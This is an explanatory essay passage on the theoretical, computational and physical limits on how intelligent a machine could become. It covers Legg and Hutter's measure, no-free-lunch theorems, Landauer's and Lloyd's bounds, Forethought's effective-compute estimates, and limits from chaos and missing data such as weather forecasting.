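The weights in Υ depend on the computer used to measure program length. Switching computers changes K by at most a constant, which matters little in most theorems about complexity. But in Υ, a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

In the toy example, suppose that on another reference machine alternation takes 5 bits and the slide only 2. The slide expert now scores 0.099 and the random agent 0.093, so they change places. The perfect player remains first with 0.146, because it does at least as well as the others in every environment.

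Leike and Hutter show how extreme this effect can be by constructing a reference machine that gives a very high weight to an environment containing a threat. The environment behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed policy, but never gives any reward again if the agent deviates. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy as long as its expected reward for doing so is more than tiny, so it never tests whether the threat is real. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, this AIXI does worse than an agent that guesses at random.

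With the same construction, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

They consider these machines unnatural, and an ordinary programming language would have no short program for such a threat. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt to average over all machines, weighted by how easily they simulate one another, ended in a proof that no such average exists. Large differences in ability, such as the one between the perfect player and the random agent, would probably remain if one ordinary language were replaced with another. The formula is much less reliable for close comparisons.

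Occam's razor is also a debatable reason for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure decisions across many environments but rejects this part of it. The tasks people care about are seldom the simplest. A city driver has to deal with traffic laws, weather and other drivers' habits, which take a very long program to describe.

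An agent that knows a lot about this particular world can therefore beat AIXI in it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which would have to learn everything from scratch. That essay also mentions Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent does better in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter later proved that *every* agent has this property if all computable environments count, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards it and punishes its rival. (Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, raise a more practical difficulty, which is that a real test can only approximate the score.)

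### No method is best at everything

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with no preference given to simple environments. The physicist David Wolpert proved versions of it in the 1990s, some with William Macready.

A small case shows why. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. Of the eight possible strings, the rule "repeat the second digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the rule "reverse the second digit" is right for the other four. Any other rule also gets four right, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another.

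Chollet used this theorem in his essay against the intelligence explosion. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and that intelligence is meaningful only in relation to a specific problem. If he is right, asking for a maximum of intelligence in general makes little sense.

In the reply MIRI published, Yudkowsky objects that the world is not a random draw from all possible problems. If every sequence were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would give no reason to expect heads on the next toss. Real coins, planets and electrons behave more regularly than that. The theorem would also imply that people are no better than an octopus at solving problems in general. People have walked on the Moon because it resembles the Earth in the ways that matter for their reasoning.

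A predictor that learns from patterns also does only slightly worse than one that doesn't when there are no patterns to find. Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after a coin has landed M heads and N tails. A predictor can be scored by how many bits are needed to record the results using its predictions, where fewer is better. Always predicting 50–50 takes 1,000 bits for 1,000 tosses. Laplace's rule takes about 1,005 bits if 500 of the tosses land heads, but only about 846 if 730 do. This saving doesn't require knowing in advance which way the coin is biased.

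Yudkowsky's reply defeats Chollet's use of the theorem, but it still follows from the theorem that anyone who calls an agent the most intelligent possible must specify which problems count and how much. Majumdar (2026) makes this a formal requirement in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that general intelligence is undefined unless one specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them, and the available resources.

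Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as generally intelligent. This is partly because he uses pass marks. Suppose a system must succeed at 99 per cent of tasks and succeeds at 99.2. If half a per cent of the mix changes from tasks it can do to tasks it cannot, its score falls to 98.7 and it fails, although it is almost as useful as before.

### The best program for a given machine

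Real machines also have to answer in time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian included this requirement in their definition of a maximum. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine has a higher expected score in the same set of environments.

Under tournament rules, a chess program that searched every line to the end might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2²⁶ bits, or about 67 million, which allows about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Since the number is finite, at least one of these programs must have the best expected result under those rules.

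Knowing that a best program exists does not help anyone find it. Russell and Subramanian found provably best programs for a much simpler task, sorting mail, in which the machine chooses among a fixed set of procedures and must answer before the next letter arrives. In one example, the procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the first 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time in 30 per cent of cases, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.21. Running the 5-second procedure alone has an expected value of 0.25, and no combination of the three does better.

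On a computer twice as fast, the slowest procedure takes 3.5 seconds and is worth 0.455, while the middle one is worth 0.375. A better machine can therefore have a higher maximum and a different best program. This notion of a maximum is the most useful one for real systems because it leaves out programs that could never finish. Under it, each combination of machine and environment has its own maximum.

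Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, takes a similar view in *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, an edited transcript of his conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compares asking whether intelligence has an upper bound to asking whether strength has one. He thinks there are "arbitrarily smart input-output functionalities" (ways of turning inputs into outputs), but that there must be a smartest one for a fixed amount of computation. For example, there are only finitely many sets of 10⁴⁰ operations, so one of them must be the best by any given standard.

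Christiano adds that a particular goal probably does have an optimal behaviour. Finding it would almost certainly require simulating every universe the machine might be in, which would be far too slow for any physical machine. This resembles AIXI, whose maximum score no program can reach. He was speculating in conversation, but his point about fixed computation follows from simple counting.

### Questions that no program can always answer

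Some limits apply to every reasoner, however fast. Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program eventually halts. Majumdar uses this result to argue against the idea of a universal problem solver, a machine that could solve every problem. No such machine can exist if "every problem" includes questions about halting. If those questions are excluded, whether one could exist depends on which problems remain.

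The theorem does not make any particular program impossible to understand. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which Turing machines with five internal states and two symbols eventually stop when started on a blank tape. The longest-running of those that stop takes 47,176,870 steps. For some machines with six states, the question of whether they stop is similar to the Collatz conjecture, a simple arithmetic problem unsolved since the 1930s.

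Mathematicians have built a machine with 745 states that runs for ever if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, but in that case the axioms cannot prove this. The axioms must therefore stop being enough somewhere between five states and 745. A more intelligent reasoner could settle many cases in that range that people have not settled, though nobody knows how many of them have proofs.

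By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Adding one of those truths as a new axiom makes it provable, but the enlarged set still leaves other truths unprovable.

Mathematicians have sometimes got past such a limit by using stronger axioms. In 1944, Reuben Goodstein proved a theorem about certain sequences of whole numbers. In 1982, Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the usual axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove it. A machine could also adopt stronger axioms, but it would need some reason to trust them, and no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

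The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that Gödel's theorem limits machines but not people, because a person can see that a certain statement is true even though the system can't prove it. Hutter thinks their argument has convincing loopholes. One is that the person can show only that the statement is true if the system is consistent. A machine can prove that too, and for a complicated system a person may have no better way than the machine to know whether it is consistent.

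### Problems that take too long

Other problems have a method that always works but takes too long. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that for a generalised form of chess, the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. The proof covers all methods, so no amount of intelligence can produce one that is fast on every position.

Extra speed helps little when the work needed to solve a problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. If the work doubles each time a problem grows by one unit, a machine a million times faster can solve problems only about 20 units larger in the same time. A machine far more intelligent than people might therefore do only slightly better on the hardest cases.

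Hutter uses codes to separate the time an agent needs from the information it needs. In the RSA code, the product of two large prime numbers is public, and anyone who finds the two primes can decode the messages. AIXI would need very little information to learn how to do this, because a short program can find the primes. But the known methods for ordinary computers would take far too long on large enough numbers. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, so a more intelligent mathematician might find one.

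We also can't infer much about typical cases from results about the worst case. The problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is among the hardest in NP, and no known method is fast for every set of cities. But in 2006 a team found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. They succeeded by using clever mathematics to rule out almost all the alternatives without checking each one. A better mathematician might go much further, even if the worst cases remain impossible.

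### Predicting a universe from inside it

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) derives a limit from the fact that a reasoner is part of the universe it studies. He considers any device that can be set up in different ways and ends by answering yes or no, such as an astronomer with a telescope, a forecasting computer, or a memory. The device *infers* a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value.

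He proves that for every device there is a yes-or-no question it cannot reliably answer. Suppose a computer will answer a question at noon by displaying "yes" or "no", and the question is whether it will display "no". Either answer will be wrong. Making the computer faster or putting the right answer into its program does not help.

In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the present state of the universe completely and could therefore predict its whole future. Wolpert's result shows that no such intellect inside the universe could announce its predictions without error, even if the universe is deterministic. The proof does not rely on chaos, missing data, quantum physics or the speed of light, though these can also make prediction harder. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), which develops the same theory, adds that the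 result holds even if the predicting device cannot refer to itself.

Another of his theorems shows that two devices cannot both infer each other's answers if each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. If they could, someone could set up the first to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, which is a contradiction. Two superintelligent machines that could be set up independently therefore could not both predict each other perfectly.

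These limits leave a great deal of room above human ability. Wolpert says they often don't matter in practice, because people usually want answers to particular questions, and for any single quantity, some device could infer it. A machine that fails on the question about its own display at noon might still forecast an election or the path of a storm much better than any person. Wolpert's theorem about two devices also does not rule out a machine that could predict every answer a person would give, while the person could not predict the machine's.

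## Physical limits on thinking machines

A machine that forecasts storms better than any person still needs energy, space and time for its calculations, and the laws of physics limit what it can do with each. Neuroscientists have worked out where the same laws limit brains, which gives some idea of how far a machine could surpass human intelligence.

### Why brains cannot simply grow

The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, communication accounts for 80 per cent of the energy used in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

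Neurons send signals along thin fibres called axons. In a larger brain the signals have further to travel, and making them faster takes much more energy. To double the speed of its signals, an axon would have to be about four times as wide and use about four times the energy. A brain twice as wide would need axons this thick just to keep its crossing time the same, and they would use still more energy because they would also be twice as long. As larger brains evolved, the delay mostly grew instead. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

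Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they are noisier. An axon produces its signals with ion channels, tiny protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. Heat makes these valves open and close at random. A thick axon has so many that one accidental opening makes no difference. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that once an axon is only 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer valves would open by accident less often, but they would take more energy to open.

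Primates partly avoid these problems because most of their neurons stay small as their brains get bigger. Humans have 86 billion neurons in a 1.4-kilogram brain, while a rodent with that many would need a 45-kilogram brain. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, an updated version of the article, adds an argument about food by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and spend up to eight hours a day looking for food. She thinks our ancestors could support more neurons only because cooking gave them more calories.

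This is good evidence that human axons are close to the smallest workable size, but much weaker evidence that human intelligence is close to a maximum, even for brains, because people with the same kind of neurons differ considerably in ability. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit on what brains can do and expects diminishing returns instead.

### What a computer escapes

According to *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about machine intelligence, axons carry signals at up to 75 metres a second, and a machine can send them about four million times faster. At 75 metres a second, a signal takes 2 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 600 kilometres in that time, so a machine that long could in principle send a signal from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

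Computers still have wiring delays. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, points out that a signal can no longer cross a whole chip in one tick of the chip's clock. The chip's parts work so fast that even delays under a billionth of a second matter.

A computer's size and power supply are also not limited by what fits in a skull or what one body can eat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. The data centre's advantage is the amount of power available, not efficiency. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate, it performs about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that current chips perform about 10¹³ per joule.

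Transistors, like axons, become unreliable when they are very small. Below about 10 nanometres, one misplaced atom of boron can change how a transistor behaves. But engineers, unlike evolution, can redesign the parts from scratch. Chip makers print circuits with light, and according to a standard formula in optics, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres could not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Chip makers still used it for the 14-nanometre generation of chips, partly by distorting the pattern in advance so that it blurred into the right shape. Markov concludes that people who run into a limit should examine its assumptions, because many limits can be avoided.

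### The energy needed to erase a bit

Some limits apply to every machine, whatever its parts. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. An experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

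Ordinary computers erase information all the time. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 does not show which of the other three inputs produced it. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the missing information must still exist somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Existing chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. If a billion gates each erased a bit three billion times a second, the minimum would be less than a hundredth of a watt, but chips with about that many gates use up to 100 watts. Cooling a computer lowers the minimum, but on Earth even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the cooling saved.

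A computer can avoid the limit by not erasing anything. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way, which is called reversible computing. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, then runs backwards to return its memory to its starting state. In principle it recovers the energy it used for each step, but in practice it needs extra memory and time, and it still has to erase its errors.

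Nobody has made reversible logic work on a large scale. Markov describes superconducting circuits, cooled to 4 kelvins, that used less energy than Landauer's minimum but apparently could not be scaled up. Reversible logic would save little energy in conventional chips, because 30 to 60 per cent of their energy goes into wires and the amplifiers along them, which only pass information on and so are already logically reversible.

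### Energy, speed and memory

Reversible computers still have a maximum speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the first. (ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds.) A simple logical operation requires such a change, so a computer can perform at most

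2E/πħ

operations a second. One joule therefore allows about 6 × 10³³ operations a second. The computer has to contain this energy but does not have to use it up. Dividing the energy among more processors makes each one slower and leaves the total unchanged.

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this bound to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

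Memory has a maximum too. According to a bound derived by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, a sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in one litre this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimates that the matter could really hold only about 2 × 10³¹. Black holes reach Bekenstein's bound exactly, but a black hole of one kilogram would be so small that it could hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

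Bekenstein's bound is far too high to matter to engineers, but it implies that a machine of limited size and energy has a finite number of distinguishable states. Russell and Subramanian's argument that a computer with a fixed memory must have a best program therefore applies to any such machine. Its intelligence must have a maximum, though that maximum may be extremely high.

### Why a larger mind is slower to integrate

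No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least 2R/c seconds to cross a machine of radius R. The delay grows with the machine, while its individual parts can work as fast as before. The table shows how many steps a processor running at a billion steps a second could take while it waited for a message from the far side:

| Width of the machine | Time for light to cross | Steps taken meanwhile |
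|---|---|---|
| A building (300 metres) | 1 microsecond | 1,000 |
| The Earth | 42 milliseconds | 42 million |
| The Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 1 trillion |

The parts of a machine as wide as the Earth's orbit would have to work alone for long periods because signals would take so long to travel between them. A large machine can still do more work in total than a small one. The delay greatly slows jobs in which each step depends on results from all over the machine, but it hardly affects jobs that divide into independent parts.

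Markov describes a theorem, published by Fisher in 1988, about how much signal delays limit the speed gained by adding processors. If a machine has unlimited processors packed together in three dimensions and must give an answer after t steps, only about t³ of them are close enough for their signals to arrive in time. Each of these can do at most t steps, so the answer can use at most about t⁴ steps of work. A job that takes a single processor at least a trillion steps will therefore take at least about 1,000 steps, however many processors are available. Markov considers this one of the few limits that are reasonably close to what engineers experience.

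Compressing a machine reduces the time messages take to cross it. In Lloyd's one-litre computer, each bit could change about ten billion times while a message crossed the machine. If the computer's one kilogram of mass were compressed into a black hole, a message could travel around it in less time than a bit takes to change, but no known technology could compress a computer that far.

### Why no working device would approach Lloyd's figure

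Lloyd's figure assumes that all the energy in the computer's mass goes into logical operations. In a real computer, nearly all of that energy stays in the mass of its particles. Releasing it would turn the memory into a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Nobody knows how to control matter in that state precisely enough to compute with it.

A second difficulty is that the computer would have to remove errors as heat through its surface. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat if more than about one in ten billion operations went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, and would use up the energy equivalent of its own mass in less than a nanosecond.

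Lloyd also estimates that a computer made from a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second if every atomic nucleus stored one bit and each bit changed 10¹⁵ times a second. The computer would have to be almost perfectly reversible, because if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, it would produce about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than 100 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

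For a conventional machine, heat is therefore a much tighter limit than the Margolus–Levitin bound. Markov reports calculations from basic physics that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would continue for another 150 to 600 years. The semiconductor industry at the time forecast 10 to 20 years.

### Forethought's estimates of the remaining room

Forethought, a research organisation, has tried to estimate how far AI could progress before it reached physical limits. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. If a new training method gets the same result with a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises tenfold.

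| Source of improvement | Remaining room (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 |
| Chip efficiency | about 6 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production, with the Sun's full output | about 9 more |

These add up to 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and 32 with the Sun's whole output. A companion paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), gives 13 for software in its summary but 12 in its main text.

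The figure for chips comes from Landauer's limit:

1. At room temperature, a joule pays for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.
2. A FLOP, one arithmetic operation, takes in two 8-bit numbers and gives out one, which loses 8 bits. Allowing for intermediate steps, Forethought rounds this up to 10 erasures.
3. The limit is therefore about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.
4. Current chips achieve about 10¹³, so there is room for a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

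The second step is optimistic. A conventional circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has hundreds of gates, most of which discard information. With 300 erasures per FLOP, the remaining room for improvement would be 5 orders of magnitude instead of 6.5. The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to move data. Forethought expects only about 2 orders of magnitude from the current kind of chip, and the rest would need new technology. However, reversible computing could raise the limit.

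The production estimate starts from AI's share of the world's electricity, which Forethought puts at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. That share could perhaps grow 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold, for a combined factor of 300,000. If the 3,000-fold increase is relative to all the energy people use, about 20 trillion watts, the panels would have to capture roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. That is physically possible, but it is hard to imagine anyone allowing it.

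The software estimate is the largest of the four and has the least support, because no physical law determines how efficient a learning method can be. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. If each operation is equally useful in a brain and in a computer, software could improve by 5 orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as people do.

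The other 7 are the midpoint of an estimate of how far human learning could itself be improved. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reached it by multiplying seven guesses:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the data relevant to the task | 3 to 10 times |
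| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

The product is between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10 because some gains may have been counted twice. The first row has the widest range. It relies on a rule about how much data language models need, and that rule may not apply to brains. It also assumes that people take in one piece of data a second, although their eyes alone supply far more.

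Davidson and Houlden acknowledge "a fair amount of guesswork" in their estimate and note that the gains would be much bigger than any on record. The largest documented gain they cite is about a hundredfold in three years. They are estimating how much more capable a system could become with the same amount of computation, and they don't expect anyone to train an expert-level system with a trillionth of today's computation.

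Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions. The note also leaves out regulation and diminishing returns, either of which could slow progress long before it reached a physical limit. The chip estimate is the most reliable of the four. At Landauer's limit, a machine using 20 watts could perform about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second, 600,000 times the common estimate for a brain. Even if that figure is 1,000 times too high, physics does not limit machines to the human level of computation.

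### A bound on computation is not a bound on intelligence

These limits all concern how many operations a machine can perform or how many bits it can store. Its intelligence also depends on how it uses them. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but Scientific American reports that the cow is no smarter. A honeybee, whose brain weighs a milligram, navigates mazes about as well as a mammal.

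Even Lloyd's computer would take too long to solve some problems if it used a poor method. If it tried to break a code by testing every possible 256-bit key, at one operation per key and 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ keys a second, it would need almost 7 × 10¹⁸ years, about 500 million times the age of the universe. As with RSA, someone who found a better method might need only an ordinary laptop.

A physical limit on computation therefore gives no figure for maximum intelligence. Davidson and colleagues convert their estimates into abilities by counting each 1,000-fold increase in effective compute as one jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On this basis, a software improvement of 12 orders of magnitude would equal four such jumps. But the conversion holds only if more computation keeps improving AI as much as it has in recent years, which no law of physics guarantees.

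## Limits set by the world rather than the mind

Even if more computation kept making machines more intelligent, the added intelligence might be of little use. Curing a disease takes data, experiments and time as well as intelligence, and some events may be impossible to predict from anything people can measure. The benefits of greater intelligence could therefore level off long before computers reached the limits set by energy and the speed of light.

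### What else a result needs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks how much being more intelligent helps with a given task when everything else stays the same. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, by analogy with an air force that gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. He lists five things that can hold back a very intelligent machine:

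- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity.
- People impose constraints, including laws, ethical rules and reluctance to change their habits.
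- The laws of physics are absolute.

Intelligence can reduce the time experiments take, but only up to a point. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium and that each test takes a month. A researcher who tests the compounds one by one needs about 500 months on average, or more than 40 years. A cleverer researcher tests a mixture of half the compounds to find out which half contains the right one, then keeps halving the remaining group in the same way, and finishes in ten months. An even cleverer one numbers the compounds in binary and tests ten mixtures at once, the first containing every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. After one month, the ten results give the ten digits of the right compound's number.

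Greater intelligence cannot improve on this plan, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities and the bacteria still need a month. It could help only by changing the problem, such as by ruling out some compounds from their chemistry or inventing a faster test. Amodei expects this to happen often. He thinks factors other than intelligence will severely limit intelligent machines at first, but the machines will gradually find ways around most of them.

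Amodei also thinks that biology is short of insight as well as data. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. For example, people had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei says his estimates are guesses, and his company sells AI.

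Amodei's list describes limits on what intelligence can achieve, not on how intelligent a machine can become. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a response on the forum LessWrong, objects that he gives no reason for AI progress to stop at the level of the best humans. It also quotes a footnote where he says that AI will keep getting smarter while other factors limit its effect.

### Slower progress and a ceiling

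In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that progress in intelligence will slow down, and gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving machines would quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that such rapid growth is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that resources and physical laws limit growth, and that performance rises more slowly than computing power.

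Thorstad's evidence is strongest for the second reason. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on it. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Replacing human researchers with machines would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems that are left to solve.

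However, progress can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI researchers need a year to double the quality of their software, and each doubling lets them do twice as much research per year. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each takes 2.5 times as much, the second takes 15 months and the third 19. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines which case applies to real software research. Thorstad's figures show that returns diminish in several fields, but they don't show that returns to AI software research diminish fast enough to prevent acceleration.

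For his fifth reason, Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, every 400 points added to a player's rating lead multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

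None of this implies a ceiling. In 2025, Arle proposed that intelligence does have one, an asymptote that it keeps approaching but never passes. Growth toward an asymptote can look like unlimited growth at first. Suppose two machines start at 0 points. With each doubling of computing power, one gains 10 points and the other closes a tenth of its remaining distance to 100. After three doublings they have 30 and about 27 points. After 20 they have 200 and about 88, and the second machine will never reach 100.

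Evidence that progress is slowing therefore does not establish that it is approaching a limit. Test scores can also suggest a limit where none exists, because nobody can score more than 100 per cent. GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score on FrontierMath Tier 4, but it failed on most of the unsolved Erdős problems.

### Why chaos makes foresight expensive

Forecasting a chaotic system is a task in which linear gains are exactly what one should expect. In such a system, small errors in the starting measurements grow roughly exponentially until the forecast is useless. If errors double every T days, the initial error is e, and the forecast becomes useless when its error reaches L, then the forecast lasts

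T × log₂(L/e) days.

Suppose errors double every two days, the initial temperature error is half a degree, and a forecast with an error of 4 degrees is useless. The error reaches 4 degrees after three doublings, so the forecast lasts six days. Halving the initial error adds two days. Making the measurements 1,024 times more accurate adds only 20 days, and requires thermometers accurate to within about a two-thousandth of a degree. A forecaster with perfect equations and unlimited computing power would have the same limits, because the error comes from the measurements.

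If errors double at a fixed rate, there is no absolute limit, since better measurements can always extend the forecast. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that there might be an absolute limit. Errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones, so each halving of the initial error might add less time than the last. If the first halving added two days, the second a day, the third half a day and so on, any number of halvings would add less than four days in total.

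### Weather beyond two weeks

The traditional limit for forecasting the weather on particular days is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later simulations raised the limit slightly. In one, reducing the initial error to a tenth of that in current forecasts extended skillful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

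Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting conditions would produce good forecasts for longer. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and a detailed reconstruction of past weather called ERA5:

1. They started GraphCast from the ERA5 record for a given time and let it forecast the next two days.
2. They compared the forecast with what had happened, and calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error.
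3. They made a small change of this kind and repeated the process many times.
4. They lengthened the forecast by three days at a time and adjusted the starting conditions again.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error after ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the adjustment to 32 days. Forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern then remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and detectably better than chance for 33 days.

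Finding the right starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. The results also don't cover thunderstorms or other small features, because the model divided the globe into squares up to about 110 kilometres wide. The adjusted conditions may also have been wrong in ways that cancelled GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to a different model, Pangu-Weather, that model's error after four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

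A follow-up strengthened this last doubt. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast's weights for each forecast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting conditions. We therefore cannot tell from a good match with later weather whether the original error came from the measurements or the model.

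Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if they improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. On their measure of the pressure pattern, these changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent instead of 79. They now say their 30-day result is less certain evidence of a longer limit because the adjustments may be overfitted, meaning that they match one particular record without correcting a real error.

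The two-week limit is thus in doubt, but nobody has shown how to beat it in a forecast made before the outcome is known. A more intelligent forecaster could not deduce the missing measurements, though it might design better satellites or work out where additional sensors would help most. It might also find ways to rely less on forecasts, just as a farmer who can irrigate does not have to know whether it will rain in 30 days.

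### Persuasion and the claim that people are near the ceiling

Nobody has equations for human affairs as good as those for the weather, so the ceiling is harder to locate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people are already close to it in some important tasks. Much of the error in these tasks is irreducible, meaning that it remains however well anyone uses the available data. A comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes their prediction that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

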